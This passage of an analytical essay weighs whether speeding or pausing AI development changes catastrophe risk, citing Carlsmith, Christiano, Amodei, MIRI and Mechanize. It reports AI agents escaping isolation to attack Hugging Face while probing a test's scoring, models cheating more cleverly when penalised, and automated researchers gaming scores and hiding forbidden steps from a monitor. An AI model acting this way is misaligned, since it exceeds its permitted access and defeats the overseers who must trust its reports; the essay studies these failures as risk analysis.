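A slowdown ends in a jump only if three conditions hold. First, the limit has to restrict the use of chips and ideas without restricting their supply. If investors stop paying for chips that nobody is allowed to use, the stockpile stays small. The supply of ideas is harder to restrict, and Carlsmith counts the difficulty of checking who is doing algorithmic research among the main obstacles to a long halt. Second, the limit has to end suddenly. If regulators released the 36-fold increase in four equal steps, each model would have about two and a half times the effective computing power of the one before. Third, developers have to be able to use the stored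 chips and ideas quickly, but they need time to build larger systems and learn to run them.

The argument has influenced what companies do. In OpenAI's early years, people there often cited the danger of a "hardware overhang" as a reason to build AI soon, while computing power was still too scarce for an explosive scale-up. A forum commenter who looked back on this reasoning thought the benefit was real and guessed that it outweighed all the direct work safety researchers would have done with more time. The commenter still rejected the argument because faster progress also gave the safety field less time to grow, which they considered a larger loss.

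One version of the argument holds that researchers should extract as many capabilities as they can from existing models now, so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that eliminating this overhang of unused capabilities cannot be clearly distinguished from discovering new ones. A commenter under the post replied that this was Christiano's point, since discovering a capability is what removes the overhang. The reply is fair, but discovering a capability early, besides preventing a later surprise, also brings forward everything that people will build on it.

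### Whether safety researchers need stronger models

Safety researchers cannot study how a model deceives people until some model is capable of it. An engineer who helps build a stronger model therefore gives them a better subject to study, and delaying her work also delays their research.

Safety researchers' need for future models is a weaker argument for acceleration than it looks. If an engineer speeds up progress by a day, the models those researchers need arrive a day sooner, but so does very capable AI. The time between the two stays the same, and researchers lose a day with the models that exist now. If they can learn nothing from current models, that loss is close to zero. They gain only if the later period gets longer, either because someone stops development once the useful models exist or because fast progress now leads to slower progress afterwards.

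Acceleration leaves less time to pass laws and train new researchers, so k is positive even when models are too weak to be worth studying.

Researchers also still have much to learn from existing models. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant compared aligning future AI now to trying to make jetliners safe while everyone still flies turboprops. Another replied that nobody has made the turboprops safe yet. Engineers patch today's models until they mostly behave, but have no theory that explains why they do. Until researchers have learned most of what they can from existing models, studying stronger ones won't help much.

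Stronger models can do more useful work. If AI systems can do alignment research, good ones could achieve more in a year than people could in a decade. A pause that began before they existed would miss most of that benefit. Carlsmith regards automated alignment research as a main reason to allow continued work on AI during a period of restraint. But the same systems can also do capability research, so the benefit depends on what their owners tell them to do.

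### Early and late time

Christiano's guess that early gains shrink by about half matters more if later years are worth more than early ones. He wrote that if the world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, it breaks even when later years are twice as good as present ones. He thought later years were worth more because people invest more in safety as the danger becomes more immediate. He guessed that most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the catastrophe.

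The model can include this by letting k vary over time. For example, a year now might reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, as before, and a later year by 4. The founder of the new company, who brought AI forward by 0.1 year when rivals did not respond, then raises the risk by 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 of a percentage point. If the world regains half of that time later, the risk falls by 0.05 × 4, which is also 0.2. The acceleration then leaves the risk unchanged, even though AI still arrives 0.05 year sooner.

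The same calculation in reverse gives the effect of a pause. The figures below are for a one-year pause and vary with how much of the lost progress developers make up after it ends.

| Progress made up after a one-year pause | When very capable AI arrives | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year later | 2 points lower |
| Half | 6 months later | No change |
| All | On the original date | 2 points higher |

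In the last row, the world gains an early year but loses a more valuable late one. A pause therefore does harm when the share of lost progress that developers make up is greater than the value of a year now divided by the value of a later year. People who think overhang is large and early safety work is nearly useless should oppose an early pause. People who think a year is worth about the same whenever it comes should support one unless developers would make up nearly all the delay.

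Christiano thought that progress had probably turned from net positive to net negative around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He suggested that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level in 2018. The world would then have had eight years between those stages instead of about three, giving people more time to respond to a danger they could already see.

He thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind and conclude that even the progress of 2023 had been beneficial, because researchers could not do good safety work until they had models in which to study the risks. But if catastrophically dangerous AI was very close, progress in 2023 could have been seriously harmful.

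Conjecture agreed that speeding up AI had gone from helpful to harmful, but put the turning point at the release of GPT-2 in 2019, or a similar event that established the current approach. It also thought that Christiano treated this approach as inevitable. In Conjecture's view, large general-purpose language models were partly an accident of history and one of the worse options for safety, and without GPT-2 and GPT-3 the field might have settled on smaller, specialised systems. If so, early acceleration did damage that a later slowdown could not repair. But Conjecture accepted that worse approaches exist, so the alternative could have been more dangerous.

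A speedup in AI progress may be partly offset by slower progress later, but the offset probably shrinks as very capable AI gets closer. A speedup in 2010 left many years for progress to slow down again, while one that comes four years before very capable AI leaves few. AI that does AI research may even reverse the effect, because a better model now makes later progress faster. In the AI Impacts data, large advances did not slow later progress, which is another reason to doubt the offset. An engineer who joins a frontier company today should not expect slower progress later to offset much of the speedup she causes.

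### Amodei's change of position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now supports slowing AI down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that pausing or slowing it made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would have done with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

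He gives two reasons for changing his position. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He worries that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

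Amodei calls current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that spending one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to make companies' operations more reliable, improve alignment, learn more about what happens inside models and test them for longer. He also wants more time for public deliberation. His estimate implies that k is much higher than 2. For example, if two years halved a 20 per cent risk, k would be 5 percentage points a year.

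Amodei gives good reasons to think that an extra year was more useful in 2026 than in 2023. His reasons are less convincing on the claim that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the comparison with bacteria applies only to experiments on models. The first step of his plan is for companies to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Outsiders could have started learning to do those evaluations in 2023, and legislators could have started on the laws, which Amodei says take time to pass while AI advances very quickly.

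In a 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, Dario Amodei wrote that people were right to be alarmed at how little developers understood their own systems. He argued that interpretability researchers had to move fast because AI as a whole was ahead of their work and advancing very quickly. Slowing the development of AI models would also have helped to close that gap.

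He can still consistently oppose the best-known proposal of 2023, an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Suppose an extra year in 2023 would have lowered the risk by 0.5 of a percentage point, and an extra year in 2026 would lower it by 2 points. The pause alone would have lowered the risk by 0.25 of a point. If developers had then made up three of the six months in 2026, losing that time would have raised the risk by 0.5 of a point, for a net increase of 0.25. If they had made up none of the delay, the risk would have ended up lower. So his view of 2023 depends on how much of the delay developers would have made up, as well as on how little researchers could learn from the models of the time.

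### A steady slowdown or a full pause

Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Advocates of a pause reply that a slowdown that lets companies keep advancing will not provide enough time.

Carlsmith prefers a system in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new stage, and in which somebody has worked out in advance how they can meet it. This also reduces overhang, because capability can rise in steps. He thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as one long pause in which researchers make a great deal of progress until the pause collapses and the race resumes as before. He doubts that a complete halt could last for decades, since many countries and companies could break it and a new government might withdraw from it. But he accepts that a simple halt could be the better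 choice if the danger is extreme and anything more refined is too complicated to set up.

The two-value version of k shows how much the timing of a delay matters. Suppose the value of an extra year rises steadily from 2 percentage points now to 6 just before very capable AI arrives, and the world can delay that arrival by two years. A pause that starts now removes 2 × 2, or 4 points. A steady slowdown that stretches the remaining four years to six spreads the extra time over every stage and removes about 8. A pause at the last moment removes 12. These figures overstate the benefit of both pauses, since researchers probably learn less in the second year of studying the same models than in the first.

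The late pause works only if developers recognise the last safe moment and stop. If the chance that they miss it is more than one in three, the steady slowdown does better. They also need to be able to pause for two years. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is in effect racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, intending to pause there and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. At 6 points a year, a one-month pause would remove half a point.

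Supporters of a steady slowdown say it avoids the problem of choosing the right moment to pause. Under one proposal, as much progress as AI made in 2025 would take five to ten years. Critics answer that choosing the right speed is just as hard, and that a pause would be easier for governments to enforce. They add that a government can lift a pause if researchers find they need stronger models. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to limit how fast it moves. He still preferred a slowdown to a pause.

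In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for pausing early. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

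He also estimated how long some milder measures would delay AI progress. Amodei had proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. In the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. At 2 percentage points per year of delay, that lowers the risk by 0.6 to 0.8 of a point. A 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the rapid phase of progress, would delay the same milestone by about four weeks.

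Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model understates this figure a little, and all the estimates are uncertain. This small effect fits the overhang argument, since a company that delays one run can keep improving the methods it will use in the next.

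## How the difficulty of alignment changes the answer

An extra year of alignment research lowers the risk only if alignment has a solution that researchers would otherwise find too late. The year doesn't help if existing methods already work or if no method could ever work, so both optimists and pessimists about alignment may see little value in extra time.

### Three cases

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that alignment is easy, meaning that developers' existing methods are good enough for very capable AI. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it can be solved with further work. She has little idea how much, so she treats every amount from 0 to 15 years, at the field's present pace, as equally likely. She gives the remaining 30 per cent to the possibility that alignment is impossible in practice, in which case very capable AI ends in catastrophe whenever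 it arrives. These weights, like the 4-year arrival date, are illustrative.

The easy case adds nothing to the risk, and the impossible case adds its full 30 percentage points. In the solvable case, researchers have a 4 in 15 chance of finishing within 4 years and an 11 in 15 chance of being too late. The total is

risk = 0.30 + 0.30 × 11/15 = 0.52.

If AI arrived a year later, the chance of finishing in time would rise to 5 in 15, and the risk would fall by 0.30 × 1/15, or 2 percentage points. For other weights, k is the weight on the solvable case divided by 15.

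| Easy / solvable / impossible | Risk if AI arrives in 4 years | Value of an extra year (k) | Risk left after any delay, however long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 52% | 2 points | 30% |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 82% | 2 points | 60% |
| 0 / 10 / 90 | 97% | 0.67 points | 90% |
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 7% | 0.67 points | 0% |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 69% | 5.3 points | 10% |

The harm from acceleration depends on how much probability is placed on the solvable case. Moving 30 percentage points from the easy case to the impossible one raises the risk from 52 to 82 per cent but leaves k at 2, so the engineer's speedup does the same damage as before. Someone who puts the risk at 97 per cent and someone who puts it at 7 per cent can agree that an extra year reduces it by two-thirds of a percentage point.

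The model also limits how much delay can reduce the risk. With weights of 40/30/30, the risk falls by 2 percentage points a year for 11 years and then stays at 30 per cent, because by then researchers have solved everything that can be solved.

The result is awkward for people who are nearly certain of catastrophe and also object strongly to small speedups. They can reasonably reply that their hopes rest on a lasting halt. At a risk of 97 per cent, each percentage point added to the chance of a permanent halt removes almost a full point of risk, as much as a delay of about a year and a half. At 52 per cent, it removes about half a point, as much as a three-month delay would. Extra time may make a halt more likely, since governments need years to negotiate one. If every extra year raised the chance of a lasting halt by 2 percentage points, k for the person at 97 per cent would rise from 0.67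 to about 2.6. Extreme pessimists who oppose acceleration therefore need to believe that extra time makes a lasting halt more likely, as well as that alignment is very hard.

### Safety work that also speeds AI up

Let W be the number of years of work that alignment needs in the solvable case, and T the number of years until very capable AI arrives. Researchers succeed if W is no more than T. Now suppose a project saves the field α years of alignment work but also brings AI forward by δ years. Researchers then succeed if

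W − α ≤ T − δ, or equivalently W ≤ T + α − δ.

The project has the same effect as delaying arrival by α − δ years, so it changes the risk by −k × (α − δ). It lowers the risk if α is greater than δ and raises it if α is smaller. The weights on the three cases affect only the size of the change, as long as the solvable case has some weight. People who agree on α and δ should therefore agree on whether such a project is worth doing, even if they disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

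The engineer can use this to compare jobs. Suppose 500 of the field's 10,000 researchers work on safety, which is within the range Christiano guessed, and that safety research responds to extra effort the same way capability research does. If she joins a safety team, with λ at 0.5 and replacement at 0.8, she saves 0.5 × 1/500 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.0008 of a year of alignment work, or about seven hours. She also advances capability by about two minutes if Christiano's guess is right, or by 21 minutes if her effect is as large as a capability engineer's. She passes the test easily in both cases, because one person is a much larger share of a small field.

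By the same arithmetic, a capability engineer could break even by spending about a twentieth of her time on equally good safety work. That is probably too little, because the model counts a lost day only as one day less for alignment research, and lawmakers, testers and negotiators lose the day as well. Christiano guessed that speeding up capabilities does ten times as much harm as an equal speedup of safety research does good. If so, α has to be more than ten times δ, and the engineer would have to spend about a third of her time on safety.

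The value of α is also hard to estimate. A method that stops today's models from flattering their users may save the field no time if very capable AI fails for a different reason. In that case α is close to zero, and even a speedup of two minutes is too much. Arguments about whether safety researchers should join frontier companies often depend on this point. One side expects the companies' ordinary training methods to produce a solution, while the other expects them to produce only better products.

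### What to do in each case

If alignment is easy, the engineer's speedup adds nothing to the risk that AI escapes human control, but people can still misuse AI that does what they ask. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment. Whoever controls superintelligence might seize power, and AI could help people develop biological weapons, drone swarms and destructive technologies that nobody has yet imagined. Aligned AI might help with some of these problems, but others will arrive before it does. People need to settle agreements to share power in advance, for example, because rivals are more likely to accept one while none of them knows who will win.

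The paper illustrates the danger by compressing the last century's technology and politics into ten years, with people thinking no faster than they do now. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the group handling the real crisis had been forced to choose within a day, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. So k may be above zero even here. If each extra year of preparation cut the chance of catastrophe through misuse by 1 point in the easy case, k would rise by 0.4 points overall.

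In the solvable case, both time and safety work help, and whether a given job does more good than harm depends on how α compares with δ. This is also the only case in which the engineer's choice between capability and alignment research changes the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI.

If alignment is impossible, a finite delay only gives people more years of life, though those years are valuable. A speedup of 21 minutes would shorten about 8 billion lives by 21 minutes each, a loss of roughly 320,000 years of life. But only a lasting halt would keep everyone from losing the future. The useful contributions would therefore be evidence strong enough to persuade governments to stop, and ways to check that they have stopped.

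Some safety work could do harm in the impossible case. A method that removes visible misbehaviour without making stronger models safe also removes warnings that might have led to a halt. For someone with the weights 0/10/90, a method that saves a month of alignment work lowers the risk by about 0.06 of a percentage point. If it also makes a lasting halt a tenth of a percentage point less likely, it adds about 0.1 of a percentage point to the risk and does more harm than good. The rule that α must exceed δ holds only for work that leaves the chance of a halt unchanged.

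### Where the model is weakest

Alignment may get harder as AI becomes more capable. The model assumes that researchers have to align AI once, but developers will go on to build stronger systems. Suppose the first very capable AI needs 3 years of alignment work and a much stronger successor needs 9. If the first arrives in 4 years and the successor a year later, researchers align the first with a year to spare but have done only 5 of the 9 years of work the successor needs when it arrives. They then depend on the first system to do the rest, and a delay between the two systems would help them as much as an equally long delay before the first.

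Even if alignment is solvable, somebody has to solve it, and the company that builds very capable AI has to know about the solution and accept its drawbacks. If companies apply an available solution only 70 per cent of the time, the risk in the solvable case is 1 − 0.7 × 4/15. With the weights 40/30/30, total risk rises from 52 to about 54 per cent, and k falls from 2 to 1.4 because an extra year of research doesn't help if the company ignores the results. A company rule or a law that raised the 70 per cent to 80 would then lower the risk by 0.8 of a percentage point, about as much as seven months' delay.

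The even spread from 0 to 15 years is a guess. People who are unsure how big a problem is often think in multiples, and would say it is as likely to take 1 to 10 years as 10 to 100. With the same three weights, that assumption gives a risk of 51 per cent, almost the same as before. But k is then about 1.6 points for arrival in 4 years and 0.8 for arrival in 8, because each further year covers a smaller part of the range. So two people who estimate the same risk can still disagree about how much a delay is worth.

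### How Anthropic has tied its strategy to difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) used almost the same three cases. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback were largely sufficient, and the main remaining dangers were misuse and shifts in power. In its intermediate scenarios, catastrophe was plausible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In its pessimistic scenario, nobody could control a system more capable than people, so developers must not build one. Anthropic gave no probabilities for these scenarios. It described a range of research that would be most valuable in the intermediate ones, which fits the result that safety work matters most there.

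The document also said what the company would do in each scenario. If alignment was easy, its safety work would speed up the benefits of AI, and it might turn to helping policymakers. In the intermediate scenarios, it would find safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, it would gather evidence that safety methods could not work and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI. If the situation was almost that bad, the world might instead halt AI progress while safety research continued.

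This plan depends on knowing which scenario is real. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI existed, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. The company concluded that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic or nearly pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not.

In November 2026, Amodei described the same issue as a choice he had faced early in his career. He thought the size of the risk from AI depended on how developers and governments behaved, so he disagreed with people who asked whether the benefits were worth the risks as if the chance of disaster were fixed. His strategy of setting an example for competitors follows from that belief. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

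Amodei's promise to stop covers less than it may seem to, because someone can believe that safe AI is possible and still expect it to take 12 more years. In the model, a person who gives the easy case a 40 per cent chance, the solvable case 60 per cent and the impossible case zero faces a 44 per cent risk if AI arrives in 4 years. Amodei's condition for stopping would never apply to that person. He does want a slower pace, which is the right response in the solvable case, but he did not say what evidence would change his mind about whether safe AI is possible. The burden of proof has also shifted since 2023, when Anthropic said it should act as though alignment might be close to impossible until evidence showed otherwise. Under Amodei's condition, the company would continue until it came to believe that safe AI is impossible.

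The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing AI development is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he repeats his earlier comparison of AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not help if the driver can't see the edge, so the driver has to stop. After Anthropic committed to a waiting period of only 14 days, he decided that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. The comparison fits well if alignment is impossible. If alignment is solvable, driving more slowly gives researchers more time to clear the fog, though stopping would still be right if the edge might be very close.

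### MIRI's argument for preparing a long halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has long regarded alignment as very hard, draws a different conclusion from the uncertainty about how hard it is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments should prepare for a halt that could last decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. An agreement that permits a long halt still lets leaders end it early if alignment turns out to be easier than they feared.

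Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². The ban would apply to new models trained with as much computation as several existing ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the limit. Groups of more than 16 advanced AI chips would have to be in monitored facilities. People could still use existing models.

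The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, four years from now a training run at the legal limit could achieve what takes 81 times as much computing today. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up.

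The restrictions would end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to build the technology. Leaders could use these conditions without first knowing which of the three cases is true. If alignment is easy, researchers can show it fairly soon. If it is impossible, nobody ever meets the conditions and the halt continues.

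With the weights 40/30/30, a five-year halt with alignment research continuing at its present pace would lower the risk from 52 to 42 per cent, and an 11-year halt would lower it to 30 per cent. With 0/10/90, a five-year halt would lower it only from 97 to 94 per cent. The model therefore supports the claim that a short halt may not be enough. But a permanent halt would be much harder to sustain. If an agreement has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, it has a 72 per cent chance of lasting 11 years, but only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting a century. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement might fail, and foresee leaders having to weigh the danger of a secret project elsewhere against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

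They acknowledge that their proposal would also mean losing benefits from better AI, create some danger of authoritarian abuse, and end America's technological lead. They add that the political will for it does not yet exist. They answer that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. That argument matters to governments that could stop AI altogether, but the engineer can't use it to work out how much harm her 21 minutes do.

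### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during an OpenAI test of its AI agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face had no part in the test. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked. Amodei adds that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

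In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, points out that the agents still followed a rule from their training against manipulating people into giving them access. Yet in the attack they clearly went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. Pachocki argues from this case that rewarding models for good behaviour can work very well on average, but relies on the situations that training covered and on the model applying the lessons elsewhere.

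Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) presents lectures in which Christiano discusses the incident where AI agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own test. He sees it as close to a rehearsal for something worse, because he thinks the agents followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would. They did not, however, view humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take complete control. He also reports that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes promising but partial.

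The incident is good evidence against the easy case, at least as OpenAI applied the methods at the time, but much weaker evidence about whether a solution exists. Suppose the engineer takes 10 percentage points away from the easy case because of it. If she moves them to the solvable case, her estimate of the risk rises from 52 to 59 per cent and k rises from 2 to about 2.7. If she moves them to the impossible case, the risk rises to 62 per cent and k stays at 2. She should be more worried either way, but she has more reason to avoid speeding AI up only if she thinks further work can fix the failure.

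Groups of AI agents may pose a separate alignment problem. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. If this holds more generally, researchers cannot show that a system is safe by testing one copy, and more alignment work remains than tests of single models suggest.

### Pachocki on alignment and scaling

In an essay published on 6 September 2026, less than two months after the attack, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. His statement has some weight because he was chief scientist of a company that was itself scaling as fast as it could.

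His main concern is generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Developers reward good behaviour and also steer a model towards the well-behaved characters in the text it first learned from. But hard training on difficult goals can teach the model to bend good-sounding reasoning to justify its preferred actions. He says there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, and that researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

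OpenAI has therefore relied heavily on reading its models' written reasoning. As long as developers reward only the results of that reasoning, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the reasoning itself. Pachocki reports that this method is gradually becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. If he is right, developers will find it harder to tell which of the three cases they are in just as the answer becomes urgent.

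The essay also contains encouraging evidence that further work on alignment helps. He says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he warns that progress on alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in intelligence. He also observes that concrete advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely tied to general progress in AI. In the model's terms, α and δ tend to come together. A project that brings an alignment solution a month closer does not improve the odds if it also brings very capable AI a month closer.

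Other researchers have become much more confident. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. His new estimate assumes that alignment research makes no further progress. In the model, every world that still needs alignment work then ends badly, so the solvable and impossible cases together can have a weight of at most 8 per cent. If catastrophe means only extinction, that puts k at about half a point or less. Christiano, by contrast, thinks that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover about as likely as not. The two have seen much of the same research, so the gap between their views shows how little the evidence settles.

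### Can AI do the alignment research?

Amodei and Pachocki both hope that AI will help to align its successors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a limited version of this idea at Anthropic. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and following malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model so that it failed less often.

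An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved the results on all of them. The evaluators rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data, and another copy of Claude checked their code before each run.

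Anthropic reports that, on each of the ten failures, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The top-scoring methods also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

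Chen and colleagues compared the results with ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unequal. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and six researchers closed 20 per cent on average, though the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

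In a further experiment that was closer to real use, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best method used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is the best evidence so far that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, though it covers only the same ten failures.

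Suppose automated researchers could do half of all remaining alignment work almost instantly. People would then solve 8 years' worth of problems in 4. With the weights 40/30/30, the risk would fall from 52 to 44 per cent. An extra year would lower the risk by 4 points instead of 2, because people would do in one year what used to take two. Automation is therefore a reason for optimism, but it also strengthens the case against hurrying, unless AI can do so much of the work that an extra year no longer matters.

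The study by Chen and colleagues does not show that AI can do half of the work. Tests already existed for all ten failures, so the agents always knew whether they were succeeding. No such test exists for whether a very capable system would behave well once it could seize power. The researchers chose these failures partly for safety, because an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed on questions that people cannot check. The paper's earlier title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), made a broader claim than the later one. The agents also mostly refined published ideas. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used one known technique. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a test, and that nobody checked whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks.

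Scher and colleagues had raised a deeper objection to automating alignment research the year before. Early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Before relying on the systems' research, people would also have to make them trustworthy or find a way to get honest work out of them anyway. Scher and colleagues wrote that such a plan might work, but that betting on it would be irresponsible.

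The agents' conduct somewhat supports that worry. The monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research runs, or 2.4 per cent. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. The monitor was a copy of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning. Anthropic adds that this may not be true of future models.

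## Whether a contributor can change the direction of AI

The engineer can offset her speedup only if people can change how AI turns out. If they can't, g in the break-even rule is zero for everyone, and a contributor affects only when AI arrives.

### The argument that AI's future is fixed

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, come close to saying that a contributor cannot change the direction of AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled roughly which technologies people will develop, and in roughly what order. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

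Barnett and colleagues' first piece of evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues conclude that an invention soon follows once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

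Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, money, tax officials and standing armies. They take this as a sign that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

In their account, governments have rarely managed to block a technology that has no good substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas, but many of them built nuclear weapons. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. American limits on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but they think cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage,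 so one generation's restraint is weak evidence that governments can block such a technology.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but deny that people can forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They think AI that fully replaces workers is such a technology. A cleaning tool still requires a person in every room to use it, while a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that a developer can only hasten full automation or wait for others to do so. They would hasten it because they expect it to produce medical cures and great wealth.

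### What a fixed destination leaves open

Inevitability alone is not a reason to help. If g is zero, bringing AI forward does good only if extra time is worthless or the benefits of earlier arrival outweigh the added risk. Barnett and colleagues' argument therefore also depends on their claim that full automation will be good. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, objects that they support this claim with a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence.

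Timing also matters more than their argument suggests. They cite the two years between when enough computing power became available and when GPT-4 was trained as a sign that invention follows quickly. But if k is 2 percentage points a year, a two-year delay lowers the risk by 4 points, far more than most contributors could achieve in any other way.

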